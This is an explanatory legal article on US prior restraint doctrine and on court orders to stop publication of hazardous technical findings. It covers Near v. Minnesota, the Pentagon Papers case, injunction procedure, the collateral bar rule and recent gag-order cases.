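# Prior restraint and the legal standard for stopping publication of hazardous findings

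## Prior restraint and court orders against publication

In United States law, a prior restraint is a government or court order that forbids speech before it takes place. The First Amendment bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and judges treat a prior restraint as a more serious violation than a fine or prison term imposed after publication. Most of the leading cases are about newspapers, pamphlets and marches, but the same rules apply when an official or a company wants to stop a scientist from publishing a hazardous finding, meaning a true technical result that could help someone cause serious harm.

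Prior restraints are usually defined as "administrative and judicial orders forbidding certain communications" that come "in advance of the time that such communications are to occur", a definition the U.S. Supreme Court took from a legal treatise in *Alexander v. United States* (1993). Ferris Alexander owned more than a dozen stores and theaters dealing in sexually explicit material. After a jury convicted him of obscenity and racketeering offenses, a judge ordered him to forfeit his businesses and almost $9 million. Alexander argued that this silenced him as effectively as a ban on future sales would. The Court disagreed, because he could open a new bookstore the next day with other money without violating a court order. Justice Kennedy, in dissent, thought the destruction of a whole inventory of lawful books and films had little in common with an ordinary fine or jail term.

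Prior restraints take two forms. The older is licensing, which requires official permission before something is published or distributed. In 16th- and 17th-century England, the government licensed every press and printer, and nothing could lawfully be published until a state or church censor had approved it. That system lapsed in 1695. American courts still allow some permit rules, such as those for parades, and require strict procedural safeguards when speech is licensed. The other form is the injunction, a court order to do or not do something, which judges enforce by punishing disobedience. The Supreme Court first applied prior restraint doctrine to injunctions in 1931.

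Prior restraint does not include subsequent punishment, which is a criminal penalty or damages imposed after publication. The prospect of ten years in prison will silence most people more thoroughly than a two-week injunction. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit nevertheless gave some reasons why the timing matters in *In the Matter of Application to Adjudge the Providence Journal Company* (1986) (*Providence Journal*). The threat of punishment "chills" speech, but a restraint "freezes" it before any audience has heard it. The judge also has to assess the words in the abstract, because they have not yet had any effects. And a judge can issue a temporary restraint without a full hearing, whereas a prison sentence or an award of damages requires one.

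### Who may ask, and the sequence of orders

Either the government or a private party can ask a court to stop a publication. The federal government did so in 1971 against newspapers that held secret papers on the Vietnam War, and in 1979 against a magazine with an article on the hydrogen bomb. Private plaintiffs have included a real estate agent who objected to pamphlets about his business methods, companies with embarrassing court filings, and victims of libel. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* notes that plaintiffs get such orders fairly freely in one area, the protection of copyrights and trademarks. Elsewhere, a private plaintiff faces the same constitutional objection as the government and usually has weaker grounds for overcoming it.

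In federal court, Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the procedure, which has three stages. *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rule's current text.

- A temporary restraining order is a short emergency injunction. A judge may issue one without telling the other side, but only if a sworn statement sets out specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable injury before the other side can be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also certify what efforts they made to give notice, and why the judge should not require it. An order issued this way lasts at most 14 days, and the judge may extend it for a like period for good cause.
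- A preliminary injunction holds until the court decides the case. The judge may issue it only on notice to the other side, and normally does so after a hearing.
- A permanent injunction comes with the final judgment and has no end date unless the court gives it one.

An applicant for either of the first two, other than the United States, must normally put up security to compensate the other side if the order turns out to have been wrong.

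*The Procter & Gamble Company v. Bankers Trust Company* (6th Cir. 1996) shows how quickly a court can block publication and how long the block can last. Procter & Gamble had sued the bank for fraud, and both companies wanted to keep their sealed filings out of *Business Week*. Shortly before six in the evening on September 13, 1995, a federal judge faxed the magazine's publisher an order not to print them, without holding a hearing or giving the publisher notice. The magazine pulled its story before a nine o'clock deadline. On September 22 the judge extended the order by ten days. On October 3, after the magazine had been blocked for almost three weeks, he made the ban permanent but released copies of the same documents to the public. He had spent the hearings on how the magazine got the papers. (A partner at the bank's law firm had handed them over, apparently unaware of the seal.) The appeals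 court held that this was the wrong inquiry for a prior restraint, though it might matter in a later prosecution, and that the companies' "vanity or their commercial self-interest" could not justify one.

Lawyers disagree about how far the doctrine applies to the last of the three stages, the permanent injunction. Justia describes it as essentially a limit on orders that precede a final judgment, because the danger lies in suppressing speech before a court has determined that the First Amendment does not protect it. But in *Alexander*, the Court listed permanent injunctions among the "classic examples" of prior restraint. Justia's reading fits libel best, because a jury can find a statement false and a judge can then forbid its repetition. *You Can't Say That* (Salvi, 2020) explains that federal appeals courts are split even on libel. Some allow such orders in certain circumstances, others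 never do, and the Supreme Court took up the question in 2005 but decided the case on a narrower ground. Opponents of a hazardous finding cannot use libel law to stop its publication, because the finding is true.

### What the applicant must show

The ordinary test for a preliminary injunction has nothing to do with speech. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), environmental groups wanted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, which they believed was injuring whales and dolphins. The Court held that a plaintiff must establish four things:

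1. that it is likely to succeed on the merits, that is, to win the case in the end;
2. that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
3. that the balance of equities, meaning the hardship to each side, tips in its favor;
4. that an injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong case could meet the second requirement by showing only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court found this too lenient for what it called an "extraordinary remedy". Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, preferred a sliding scale, under which a plaintiff very likely to win could get an injunction with a lower likelihood of harm. The majority then ruled for the Navy mainly on the third and fourth requirements, giving great deference to senior officers' judgment of what their crews needed. Under this decision, someone who seeks to stop a publication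 because it might enable a catastrophe fails the ordinary test if the harm is merely possible, even before a court considers the First Amendment. The decision also shows that judges give weight to military officials' testimony about danger.

Speech cases add a far heavier burden. Courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. The best-known standard for national security cases is Justice Stewart's from 1971, which requires the government to prove that disclosure will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. The burden applies to temporary orders too. Judges normally grant these to preserve the status quo while they decide, but the Sixth Circuit called a restraining order on the press "a different beast". Newspapers ordinarily publish news promptly, so an order to wait changes the status quo. The Sixth Circuit also limited orders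 without notice in speech cases, requiring the applicant to show that it was impossible to reach the other side and give them a chance to take part.

### Contempt and the collateral bar rule

A person who disobeys an injunction commits contempt of court, which may be civil or criminal. Civil contempt pressures the person to comply. For example, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *First Circuit affirms civil contempt order against reporter* (2004) describes a fine of $1,000 a day on a television reporter until he named a confidential source. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. It is the main worry for someone who publishes against an order, since a daily fine cannot undo the publication.

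Someone who violates an injunction usually cannot argue in defense that it was unconstitutional. Lawyers call this the collateral bar rule, and its leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). On April 10, 1963, an Alabama judge, at the request of city officials and without notice to the other side, forbade civil rights leaders to hold street parades without a permit. Martin Luther King Jr. and seven other Black ministers marched, or helped others to march, on Good Friday and Easter Sunday without first asking the judge to lift his order. The judge sentenced each of them to five days in jail and a $50 fine, and refused to consider their argument that the order and the parade ordinance behind it violated the Constitution.

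The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. It conceded that both the ordinance and the injunction raised substantial constitutional questions, but held that the ministers should have raised them by moving to dissolve or modify the injunction, because "no man can be judge in his own case". Two years later, according to the encyclopedia entry *Walker v. Birmingham*, the Court struck down the ordinance in another case from the same events. The ministers had been right about the ordinance, but that was no defense because they were convicted of disobeying the injunction. Chief Justice Warren objected in his dissent that someone prosecuted under an unconstitutional statute can raise its unconstitutionality as a defense, and that the city had removed this defense by copying its ordinance into an injunction.

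The majority left open two possible exceptions. It wrote that the case would look different if the marchers had gone to court first and met "delay or frustration". It also noted that this was not an injunction that was "transparently invalid or had only a frivolous pretense to validity".

The First Circuit turned that last remark into a rule in *Providence Journal*. In 1985 the FBI released records of its bugging, two decades earlier, of Raymond L.S. Patriarca, a reputed organized crime figure who had since died. His son sued, and on November 13 a federal judge ordered the newspaper not to publish the records until a hearing two days later. The *Journal* printed its story on November 14. The judge fined the company $100,000 and gave its executive editor, Charles Hauser, a suspended 18-month sentence with 200 hours of public service. The appeals court reversed both penalties. It held that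 the order was transparently invalid, and that the newspaper could therefore challenge it by violating it, because the only interest in secrecy was privacy, other news organizations already had the same records, and the son could have sued for damages after publication.

The exception is narrow. If an order had "any pretence to validity" when the judge issued it, the collateral bar rule applies. In its 1987 rehearing of *In the Matter of Application to Adjudge the Providence Journal Company*, the full First Circuit added that even a publisher facing a transparently invalid order must first make a good faith effort to get emergency relief from the appeals court, and may publish only if it cannot get a hearing or a decision in time. The judges admitted that this was technically dictum, a statement not needed to decide the case. The Supreme Court disposed of the case on procedural grounds in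 1988 and never settled the matter. By Hauser's count in the Indiana University Media School's *Do they defiantly put themselves "above the law"?*, that ruling came two and a half years after the story ran. The Fifth Circuit had earlier applied the collateral bar rule in a contempt case over a gag order on the press. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defenses—Violation of an Invalid Decree*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, mentions only "a possible exception".

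### A researcher with an order in hand

Suppose a researcher in Boston is due to present a hazardous finding at a conference on Friday morning. At noon on Thursday, she receives a temporary restraining order that forbids her to disclose her method. The federal government obtained the order without notifying her.

A researcher under a court order not to publish should first read exactly what the order forbids. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the judge to describe the prohibited acts in reasonable detail. She may still say anything outside that description, but she risks contempt if she misjudges its limits. The order also binds her lawyers and anyone who knows of it and acts in concert with her, so a colleague who gives the talk in her place could be in contempt too.

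Her next step is to ask the judge who signed the order to dissolve it, or at least narrow it. The rule sets two days' notice for such a motion, which is too long, so she must ask for less. The publisher of *Business Week* made the mistake of skipping this step. It went straight to the appeals court, which held that it had no power to review a temporary order, and then to the Supreme Court, where Justice Stevens, acting alone, denied its request in *McGraw-Hill Cos., Inc. v. Procter & Gamble Co.* (1995). He assumed that the trial judge would have lifted the order if asked promptly, and that a refusal would have given the appeals court a ruling it could review.

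If the judge refuses, or has not ruled by evening, she asks the First Circuit for emergency relief. Courts differ on whether temporary orders are appealable, so her lawyer would probably also request a writ of mandamus, a discretionary command from a higher court to a lower one. She should record the time of every filing, because the First Circuit expects her to prove later that she made a good faith effort.

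On Friday morning, with no answer from anyone, she has to choose. If she stays silent, she loses the talk and perhaps credit for being first, but she commits no crime and keeps her constitutional claim. Her case can continue after the order expires, because courts will review short restraints that would otherwise always lapse before an appeal. If she speaks, she risks prosecution for criminal contempt, and her best defense is that the order was transparently invalid. Her efforts the day before put her in a better position than the Birmingham ministers were in, but her order is harder to attack than the *Journal*'s. The First Circuit named national security as one of the few interests that might justify a restraint, and an order based on sworn statements from security officials would very likely have at least a "pretence to validity". If so, she could be convicted even if a higher court later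 held that the judge should never have signed it.

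## Near v. Minnesota and the presumption against prior restraint

The presumption against prior restraints comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a case about a Minneapolis scandal sheet. A Minnesota law of 1925 classed any regularly published "malicious, scandalous and defamatory newspaper" as a public nuisance, a category for continuing harms to a community, such as brothels. A county attorney could ask a judge for an injunction to shut such a paper down. If he refused, the state attorney general could ask, and if both refused, any citizen of the county could. The state did not have to prove that the paper had printed anything false, and truth was a defense only if the publisher had also acted "with good motives and for justifiable ends". Anyone who disobeyed an injunction faced a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in the county jail.

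Jay Near and Howard Guilford published nine issues of the *Saturday Press* between September and November 1927. They claimed that a Jewish gangster controlled gambling, bootlegging and racketeering in Minneapolis, that the police chief, Frank Brunskill, took part in graft, and that the county attorney, Floyd Olson, knew of it and did too little. Much of the writing was crudely antisemitic. Gangsters shot Guilford after the first issue, and Brunskill stopped vendors from selling the paper on the ground that it was "inciting to riot", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota*.

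Olson then sued under the 1925 law. On November 22 a judge banned all nine existing issues and any future ones until he could hear the case. At a brief trial, the state submitted its complaint and copies of the paper, and Near objected on constitutional grounds but offered no evidence. The judge permanently forbade the defendants to publish any "malicious, scandalous or defamatory newspaper, as defined by law", under that name or any other.

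Near could not have afforded an appeal to the Supreme Court on his own. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Near v. Minnesota* credits a publisher named McCormick with bringing in the American Newspaper Publishers Association, which paid for the lawyers. Two justices, including Chief Justice Taft, died in March 1930, and the Society thinks Near would probably have lost before the old court. Both replacements voted for him, and he won five to four.

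### Hughes's opinion and its exceptions

Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, who had recently joined the Court, judged the law by how it worked rather than by its use of the word "nuisance". Officials could bring a publisher before a judge, who would close the paper unless the publisher proved that his charges were true and his motives good. To start printing again, the publisher would also have to satisfy the judge about the new paper. Hughes called this "of the essence of censorship".

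Hughes turned to William Blackstone, the 18th-century English jurist, who had written that liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications". Under this view, a publisher may print what he likes but must take the consequences if it proves unlawful. American critics had found this too narrow, since a government that could punish harmless publications afterwards would leave the press little liberty. But Hughes pointed out that they objected to what Blackstone had left out, and that they too thought immunity from previous restraint deserved special emphasis. He added that for about 150 years there had been almost no attempts in America to restrain publications about official misconduct. He did not ask whether the *Saturday Press* had told the truth, because in his view freedom from previous restraint did not depend on proof of truth.

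Hughes then conceded that the protection "is not absolutely unlimited", though he would recognize limits "only in exceptional cases". He named several:

- In wartime, a government might stop people from obstructing recruitment. It might also keep out of print "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops".
- It might enforce "the primary requirements of decency" against obscene publications.
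- It might protect the community against incitement to violence and to the overthrow of the government by force.
- It might forbid words "that may have all the effect of force", a phrase from an earlier labor case.

He also left open how far courts may restrain publications to protect private rights.

Hughes's discussion of the exceptions was dictum, because the case did not turn on them. "These limitations are not applicable here", he wrote. He supported the troopship example only with the remark that no one would question it and a footnote to a book on free speech. Later national security cases still start from that example because it is the Court's first description of true information that a government may keep out of print. The information is specific, an enemy is ready to use it, and the loss of a ship cannot be undone. The need for secrecy also ends when the ship arrives. Hughes did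 not say which of these features matter, and a hazardous technical finding may share some of them and lack others.

### The dissent

Justice Pierce Butler, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had misread Blackstone. He argued that Blackstone had condemned restraint by the English licensers, and Minnesota had no such official. Near and Guilford had published nine issues freely, and the judge ordered them to stop only after a trial had found their business to be a nuisance. Butler called it "fanciful" to compare such a decree with licensing. He also found it hard to see why a state could enjoin a lewd magazine, as Hughes seemed to accept, but not a business of malicious defamation. And he thought libel law was useless against "any insolvent publisher" bent on blackmail.

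Butler had a good historical case, since Blackstone was writing about licensers. Hughes replied that the injunction in practice forbade a kind of newspaper, rather than particular statements that a court had found unlawful. Its wording was so broad that Near could find out whether a new article was allowed only by asking the judge or risking jail. The nine earlier issues did not change this, Hughes wrote, because a publisher "does not lose his right by exercising it". This answer is weaker against an order that covers one identified text and follows a full trial, but the Court was not considering such an order in 1931.

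Butler's point about obscenity arose again in a Texas case, where nuisance law let courts ban a theater's future films because it had shown obscene ones. In *Vance v. Universal Amusement Co.* (1980), the Supreme Court recounted that the trial court had read *Near* to require special care whenever a nuisance order reaches future speech that the First Amendment may protect. The Court agreed that the Texas scheme was unconstitutional, because it restrained films that no court had yet found obscene. So to rely on one of Hughes's exceptions, the government has to show that the particular material falls within it.

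### From exceptional cases to a heavy presumption

*Near* allowed restraints "only in exceptional cases" but set no standard of proof. The Court gradually settled that whoever wants a restraint must show that the case is exceptional. In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), a case about a Rhode Island commission that pressed distributors to drop certain books, it wrote that "any system of prior restraints" reaches the Court "bearing a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity". Justia places this beside Hughes's account of press freedom and a later sentence about the "heavy burden" of justification. Courts now quote the "heavy presumption" and "heavy burden" formulas together.

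The "heavy burden" comes from *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971). The Organization, a community group in Chicago's Austin neighborhood, accused a real estate agent named Keefe of frightening white homeowners into selling by telling them that Black families were moving in. Its members handed out leaflets about him in Westchester, the suburb seven miles away where he lived. Keefe argued that the leaflets invaded his privacy and were meant to coerce rather than inform, and an Illinois court ordered the group to stop distributing them anywhere in the town. That "temporary" injunction had been in force for more than three years when the Supreme Court reversed it by eight votes to one (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe*). Chief Justice Burger held that Keefe had not met his burden and that the First Amendment covered the leaflets even if they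 were meant to pressure him.

*Keefe* widened the rule in two ways. *Bantam Books* concerned a system of restraints run by public officials, whereas Burger applied the presumption to a single court order and placed the burden on a private person. The Court did not specify in either case how likely or how grave a harm must be to overcome the "heavy" presumption, or what evidence would prove it. It did not need to in *Keefe*, which concerned a real estate agent's reputation.

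### Why a restraint counts as worse than a penalty

The presumption makes sense only if stopping speech in advance is worse than punishing it later. Pieced together from the opinions and the scholarship, the argument runs like this:

1. A restraint stops the words before an audience hears them, so nobody outside the case can judge whether they were dangerous.
2. One official decides, without a jury and usually on less evidence than a criminal conviction requires.
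3. The speaker must obey at once, even if the order is wrong.
4. A government with this power will therefore suppress more lawful speech than a government that can only punish, and the public will find it harder to discover the mistakes.
5. Punishment afterwards nearly always protects the public well enough.

It follows that a court should demand a much stronger reason for a restraint than for a penalty.

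Thomas Emerson, a Yale law professor, gave the classic defense of the presumption against prior restraint in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955). He was thinking mainly of licensing, which brings every work before a censor, whereas prosecutors pursue only a few cases. A censor can suppress a work simply by refusing to license it, but a prosecutor has to assemble evidence, persuade a jury and defend the decision in public. Emerson also thought that the job itself inclines censors to suppress material.

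Unlike administrative licensors, judges do not read everything before it is published, and their careers do not depend on finding things to ban. John Jeffries built on that difference in *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983), where he argued that the doctrine lumps licensing together with injunctions and should no longer be a separate category of First Amendment law. He accepted that administrative licensing is dangerous, but argued that an injunction may do less damage to free speech than a criminal statute does. An injunction binds named people and describes what they may not publish, while a vaguely worded statute deters everyone it might cover. The person under an injunction also gets a judge's ruling before risking prison. If Congress made it a crime to publish "dangerous" results in cryptography, hundreds of researchers would hold back harmless papers, and no one would know how many.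 An injunction against one paper would leave the rest of the field free to publish.

That example also weakens the first premise, because a threat of punishment can keep words from an audience just as a court order does. The defender must then rely on the quality of the decision. Vincent Blasi made this argument in *Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint* (1981), which sought to identify what licensing and injunctions have in common. He argued that both are easy to overuse and that both have an official judge speech in the abstract. He also objected to the assumption behind them, that speech is dangerous enough to need the state's approval before it reaches the public. At a criminal trial, by contrast, the prosecution has to address what happened after publication, and if nothing happened, the jury will hear about it.

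Alexander Bickel, the Yale professor who argued for the *New York Times* in 1971, distinguished injunctions from criminal laws mainly by the obedience that injunctions require. His book *The Morality of Consent* (1975) is the source of the contrast between punishment that "chills" and restraint that "freezes", which the First Circuit used in *Providence Journal*. The contrast depends largely on the collateral bar rule, which generally prevents people who defy an injunction from arguing in their defense that it was invalid, as people who defy a statute can. Stephen Barnett, in *The Puzzle of Prior Restraint* (1977), accepted that this difference was real but doubted that the other reasons offered for the doctrine did much to distinguish an injunction from a criminal law. If he was right, letting people charged with contempt challenge the order's validity would be a simpler remedy than a presumption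 against injunctions. California's courts already largely allow this.

Critics of the presumption are most persuasive about permanent injunctions issued against a particular text after a full trial. By then the judge has read the text and both sides have called witnesses, so the decision is much less abstract or rushed. The critics are much less persuasive about a restraining order that a judge signs within hours on one side's sworn statement. An order against a hazardous finding would almost certainly begin that way, because the applicant would be trying to get it before the finding was published.

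### Harm that no penalty could deter or repair

The last premise, that punishment afterwards protects the public well enough, is plausible for libel. A newspaper with assets and a reputation will check a story if it may have to pay for mistakes, and damages partly compensate the victim. The premise fails when the harm is large enough. Suppose a researcher who owns $1 million wants to publish a finding that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, a hundred times what she could ever pay. If the damage occurs, her victims will recover at most one cent for every $1,000 they lose. The threat of prison gives her more to lose, but only if a statute makes the publication a crime, and imprisoning her does nothing for the victims.

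The majority and dissent in *Near* were closer on the limits of later penalties than their votes suggest. Butler's dissent warned of insolvent publishers, who cannot pay libel damages. Hughes's majority opinion accepted that the government could stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships, where the harm would be greater and fining the editor afterward would not undo the loss of a ship. This exception is best understood as an admission that the ordinary preference for later penalties does not hold when a penalty can neither prevent nor repair the loss.

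The other premises still hold, and some become stronger. A judge asked to prevent a catastrophe has to assess it in the abstract, because nothing like it has happened yet. Everyone will know she was wrong if she allows publication and disaster follows, but probably no one will ever find out if she forbids a harmless paper. A cautious judge will therefore lean toward forbidding publication, and officials who know this have reason to claim the greatest danger they can support. Judge Learned Hand's rule, which discounts the gravity of a harm by its improbability, could in principle limit such claims, but the court needs a credible estimate of the probability to apply it.

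The troopship case is also unusually easy to prove. The sailing date is written down, the enemy is known to have submarines at sea, and the need for secrecy ends within weeks. With most technical findings, the government would have to show that someone hostile will read the paper, can carry out the method and would not otherwise have found it. The order might also have to last for years.

Injunctions are also enforced through a penalty, punishment for contempt, which weakens the argument that restraints are needed because penalties do not deter. Someone whom no prison term would stop has little reason to fear a contempt sentence. An order makes the most difference to a law-abiding researcher who thinks her result is harmless or her right to publish is clear, but who would stop if a judge told her to. She is also the person whose judgment about the danger is most likely to deserve a hearing.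 The size of the possible harm is therefore a good reason to keep an exception to the presumption, but it does not justify lowering the standard of proof for invoking that exception.

### How often courts still issue such orders

The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, notes that the Supreme Court has consistently rejected prior restraints on the press for nearly a century, while lower courts continue to issue them. Its database, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, recorded five court-ordered restraints on journalists for 2022, which the Reporters Committee describes in *Court-ordered prior restraints test judicial system's built-in checks*. Judges lifted three of the orders, including one that had kept the *New York Times* from publishing legal memos written for the activist group Project Veritas. A Pennsylvania township dropped the lawsuit behind the fourth. In the fifth case,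 a court in California ordered journalists to stop contacting people who had written public letters supporting a teacher. That order remained in place, though the news organization said it would not comply.

The count rose to 11 in 2023, a record at the time, and courts added three more in the first three months of 2024, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *A worrisome pace for gag orders* (2024). These numbers are small for a country with thousands of courts, but they are incomplete because the Tracker follows journalists and would not normally record an order against a scientist or a software company. The recent orders that the Tracker and the Reporters Committee describe mostly protect privacy, fair trials or lawyers' confidences, so their poor record on review is weak evidence of how judges would treat sworn testimony about a threat to national security.

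A recent Arizona case shows how long an appeal can take. On December 31, 2025, a judge in Holbrook held a public video hearing for a man accused of murdering his wife. The couple's two daughters wanted to read statements opposing the conditions of his release. After the first had spoken, the judge acknowledged that a reporter was listening and, at the request of both prosecution and defense, barred the media from publishing what the daughters said. The television station KPNX asked the court that day to lift the order, but a second judge refused. The Arizona Court of Appeals struck it down almost 11 months later, on November 24, 2026, as the Tracker reports in *Arizona appeals court lifts media gag order on murder case hearing*. All three appeals judges found that the order violated the Arizona constitution, and two found that it also violated the First Amendment.

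The other case began in New Jersey on May 28, 2026, when *New Brunswick Today*, a local news outlet, posted leaked security footage from a high school. It showed guards searching a 16-year-old student and finding an airsoft gun, which led to a lockdown. The school board sued the next day. Judge Thomas McCloskey received the case at about 2:45 p.m. and opened a video hearing at 3:00. He wrote in the Superior Court of New Jersey's *Order and Judgment Modifying Temporary Restraints* (2026) that he relied heavily on a sworn statement from the school superintendent and saw the footage only when someone sent him a link during the hearing. He ordered the outlet to take the video down and, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, added from the bench that even describing it would violate his order. The outlet's lawyers went to the appeals court before asking McCloskey to dissolve the order, and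 the judges turned them away for that reason, as had happened to *Business Week* in 1995.

McCloskey narrowed the order on July 9, after six weeks. *New Brunswick Today* could now write about the incident and repost the video if it concealed the minors' identities and first submitted the edited footage to the school board for approval. McCloskey wrote that he was balancing the students' privacy against the prior restraint doctrine, which treats the heavy presumption as one factor to be weighed. Reason's *A New Jersey judge defies the First Amendment by censoring news coverage* (2026) argues that this contradicts the Supreme Court's precedents. *Keefe*, where a privacy claim also failed to justify a ban on leaflets, supports that view. The approval requirement is close to what Blackstone condemned, since a public body must approve the footage before anyone may see it. The school board is also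 the plaintiff, and its guards appear in the footage.

The July order also applied the conditions to "the press" in general. Caitlin Vogus of the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) objected that judges have no authority to bind unidentified journalists who are not parties to the case. *New Brunswick Today* appealed, and in September the Goldwater Institute (2026), a free-market legal and policy group, filed a brief supporting the outlet. The state's appellate courts had by then refused to expedite the appeal, so the restrictions stayed in force while the outlet waited for a ruling.

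## New York Times v. United States and the test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm

In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice William Brennan could find no earlier case in which the federal government had asked a court to keep a newspaper from printing information it already had. The test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion.

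The history, which became known as the Pentagon Papers, covered 1945 to 1967 and filled 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages. The Defense Department had classified every page "Top Secret-Sensitive". As Kobrick recounts in *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (2019), Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had helped write the study and had since turned against the war, photocopied it and gave copies to a *New York Times* reporter in March 1971. President Nixon first thought the study would embarrass his Democratic predecessors, but after talking to his advisers he decided to sue.

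### Fifteen days in June 1971

Sims (1993), in *Triangulating the Boundaries of the Pentagon Papers*, traces the litigation from complaint to final judgment, which took fifteen days. These were the main steps:

- June 13: The *Times* published its first article.
- June 15: After the third article, the Justice Department sued in New York. Judge Murray Gurfein, who was hearing his first case as a judge, issued a temporary restraining order.
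- June 18: Gurfein took evidence, partly behind closed doors. The *Washington Post*, which had obtained its own copy, began a series that day. The government sued it in Washington in the late afternoon, and Judge Gerhard Gesell refused a restraining order about three hours later.
- June 19: At 1:20 a.m. the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed Gesell by two votes to one, too late to stop that day's paper. In the afternoon Gurfein refused a preliminary injunction but left his temporary order in place so that the government could appeal.
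- June 21: Gesell heard evidence from 8 a.m. and refused a preliminary injunction shortly before 5 p.m. The appeals court kept the *Post* under restraint.
- June 23: The Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, voted five to three to send the *Times* case back to Gurfein for hearings on the items the government considered most dangerous. The D.C. Circuit upheld Gesell by seven votes to two.
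- June 25: The justices agreed to hear both cases. Until they ruled, the newspapers could print only what the government had not listed as dangerous. The list was so broad that neither printed anything.
- June 26: The justices heard argument, less than two hours after receiving the briefs.
- June 30: The Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three and lifted every restraint.

None of the five courts found a preliminary injunction justified. Temporary orders nevertheless kept the *Times* from publishing the papers for fifteen days and the *Post* for eleven.

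### Three paragraphs and nine opinions

The Supreme Court gave its own reasons in three paragraphs. It quoted the "heavy presumption" from *Bantam Books* and the "heavy burden" from *Keefe*, noted that both trial judges and the D.C. Circuit had found the burden unmet, and agreed. It did not explain what would have met the burden, so readers have to look for that in the nine separate opinions, one from each justice.

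| Justice | Vote | Standard or ground |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo Black | For the newspapers | The press may publish news "whatever the source, without censorship, injunctions, or prior restraints" |
| William Douglas | For the newspapers | The First Amendment leaves "no room for governmental restraint on the press" |
| William Brennan | For the newspapers | The government must prove that publication will "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause an event "kindred to imperiling the safety of a transport already at sea" |
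| Potter Stewart | For the newspapers | The government must prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people" |
| Byron White | For the newspapers | The government has not met its "very heavy burden", "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization" |
| Thurgood Marshall | For the newspapers | A court may not use contempt to prevent "behavior that Congress has specifically declined to prohibit" |
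| Warren Burger | For the government | No standard yet; finish the trial first, with the restraints in place |
| John Harlan | For the government | A judge asks only whether the subject falls within the President's foreign relations power and whether the head of the department has personally decided that disclosure "would irreparably impair the national security" |
| Harry Blackmun | For the government | A "weighing, upon properly developed standards", of the press's broad right to print against the government's "very narrow right" to prevent |

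Black and Douglas joined each other's opinions, as did Stewart and White. Burger and Blackmun joined Harlan's.

Black thought the Court should have lifted the restraints without hearing argument. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, arguing for the government, had told him it was "equally obvious" that "no law" in the First Amendment does not mean "no law". Black answered that the framers had meant to outlaw exactly this kind of injunction. Douglas agreed, and added that the papers were "all history, not future events", with nothing more recent than 1968. His opinion is slightly less absolute than Black's because he left open what the war powers might allow if Congress had declared war, which it had not done in Vietnam.

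### Stewart's words and Brennan's

Stewart's "surely" and Brennan's "inevitably" both require near certainty that publication will cause direct and immediate harm. The two justices differed on the kind of harm. Stewart's "irreparable damage to our Nation or its people" could take many forms, whereas Brennan required an event like the loss of a troopship, the example Chief Justice Hughes had used in *Near*. Brennan also read the Court's earlier cases as allowing a restraint only when the nation is at war.

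Brennan assumed only for the sake of argument that a court could, even in peacetime, enjoin the publication of information that would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust". He then observed that the government had not even alleged that publishing the papers would cause anything of the kind.

Suppose that in peacetime someone is about to publish a method that will certainly and immediately destroy the records of every American bank beyond recovery. Stewart's wording clearly covers this case. Under Brennan's test, a judge would first have to decide whether a financial collapse is similar to the sinking of a troopship.

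Brennan, unlike Stewart, also discussed temporary orders. He applied his test to "even the issuance of an interim restraining order", so the government would have to prove its case before it could get any order. He rejected restraints based on "surmise or conjecture" and insisted that officials show a judge the basis for their fears. On his view, Gurfein should not have stopped the *Times* on June 15, before seeing any evidence.

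Stewart justified such a strict test by pointing to the President's enormous and largely unchecked power over defense and foreign affairs. The only effective check on that power may be an informed public, which needs a free press. He accepted that the government needs secrets, but thought the executive branch should keep them through its own rules and discipline rather than ask judges to do it.

### The missing statute

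No act of Congress authorized the injunctions. The government had argued in the lower courts that the newspapers were violating section 793(e) of the Espionage Act, which makes it a crime for someone with unauthorized possession of defense information to "communicate" it to people not entitled to receive it. Gurfein rejected this argument because Congress had used the word "publish" in other sections of the act but not in that one. According to Sims, the government dropped it on appeal. In the Supreme Court, the government relied on the President's inherent powers over foreign affairs and the armed forces.

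Marshall thought Congress's earlier decisions settled the case. In 1917 Congress had refused to let the President ban the publication of defense information in wartime, and in 1957 it had refused to make the disclosure of secret documents a crime for everyone. The government could prosecute the newspapers if an existing statute covered them, but if none did, a judge who granted an injunction would be making a law that Congress had rejected. Marshall also noted that an administration might prefer an injunction because it needs to convince only one judge and can punish disobedience as contempt more easily than it could win a conviction from a jury.

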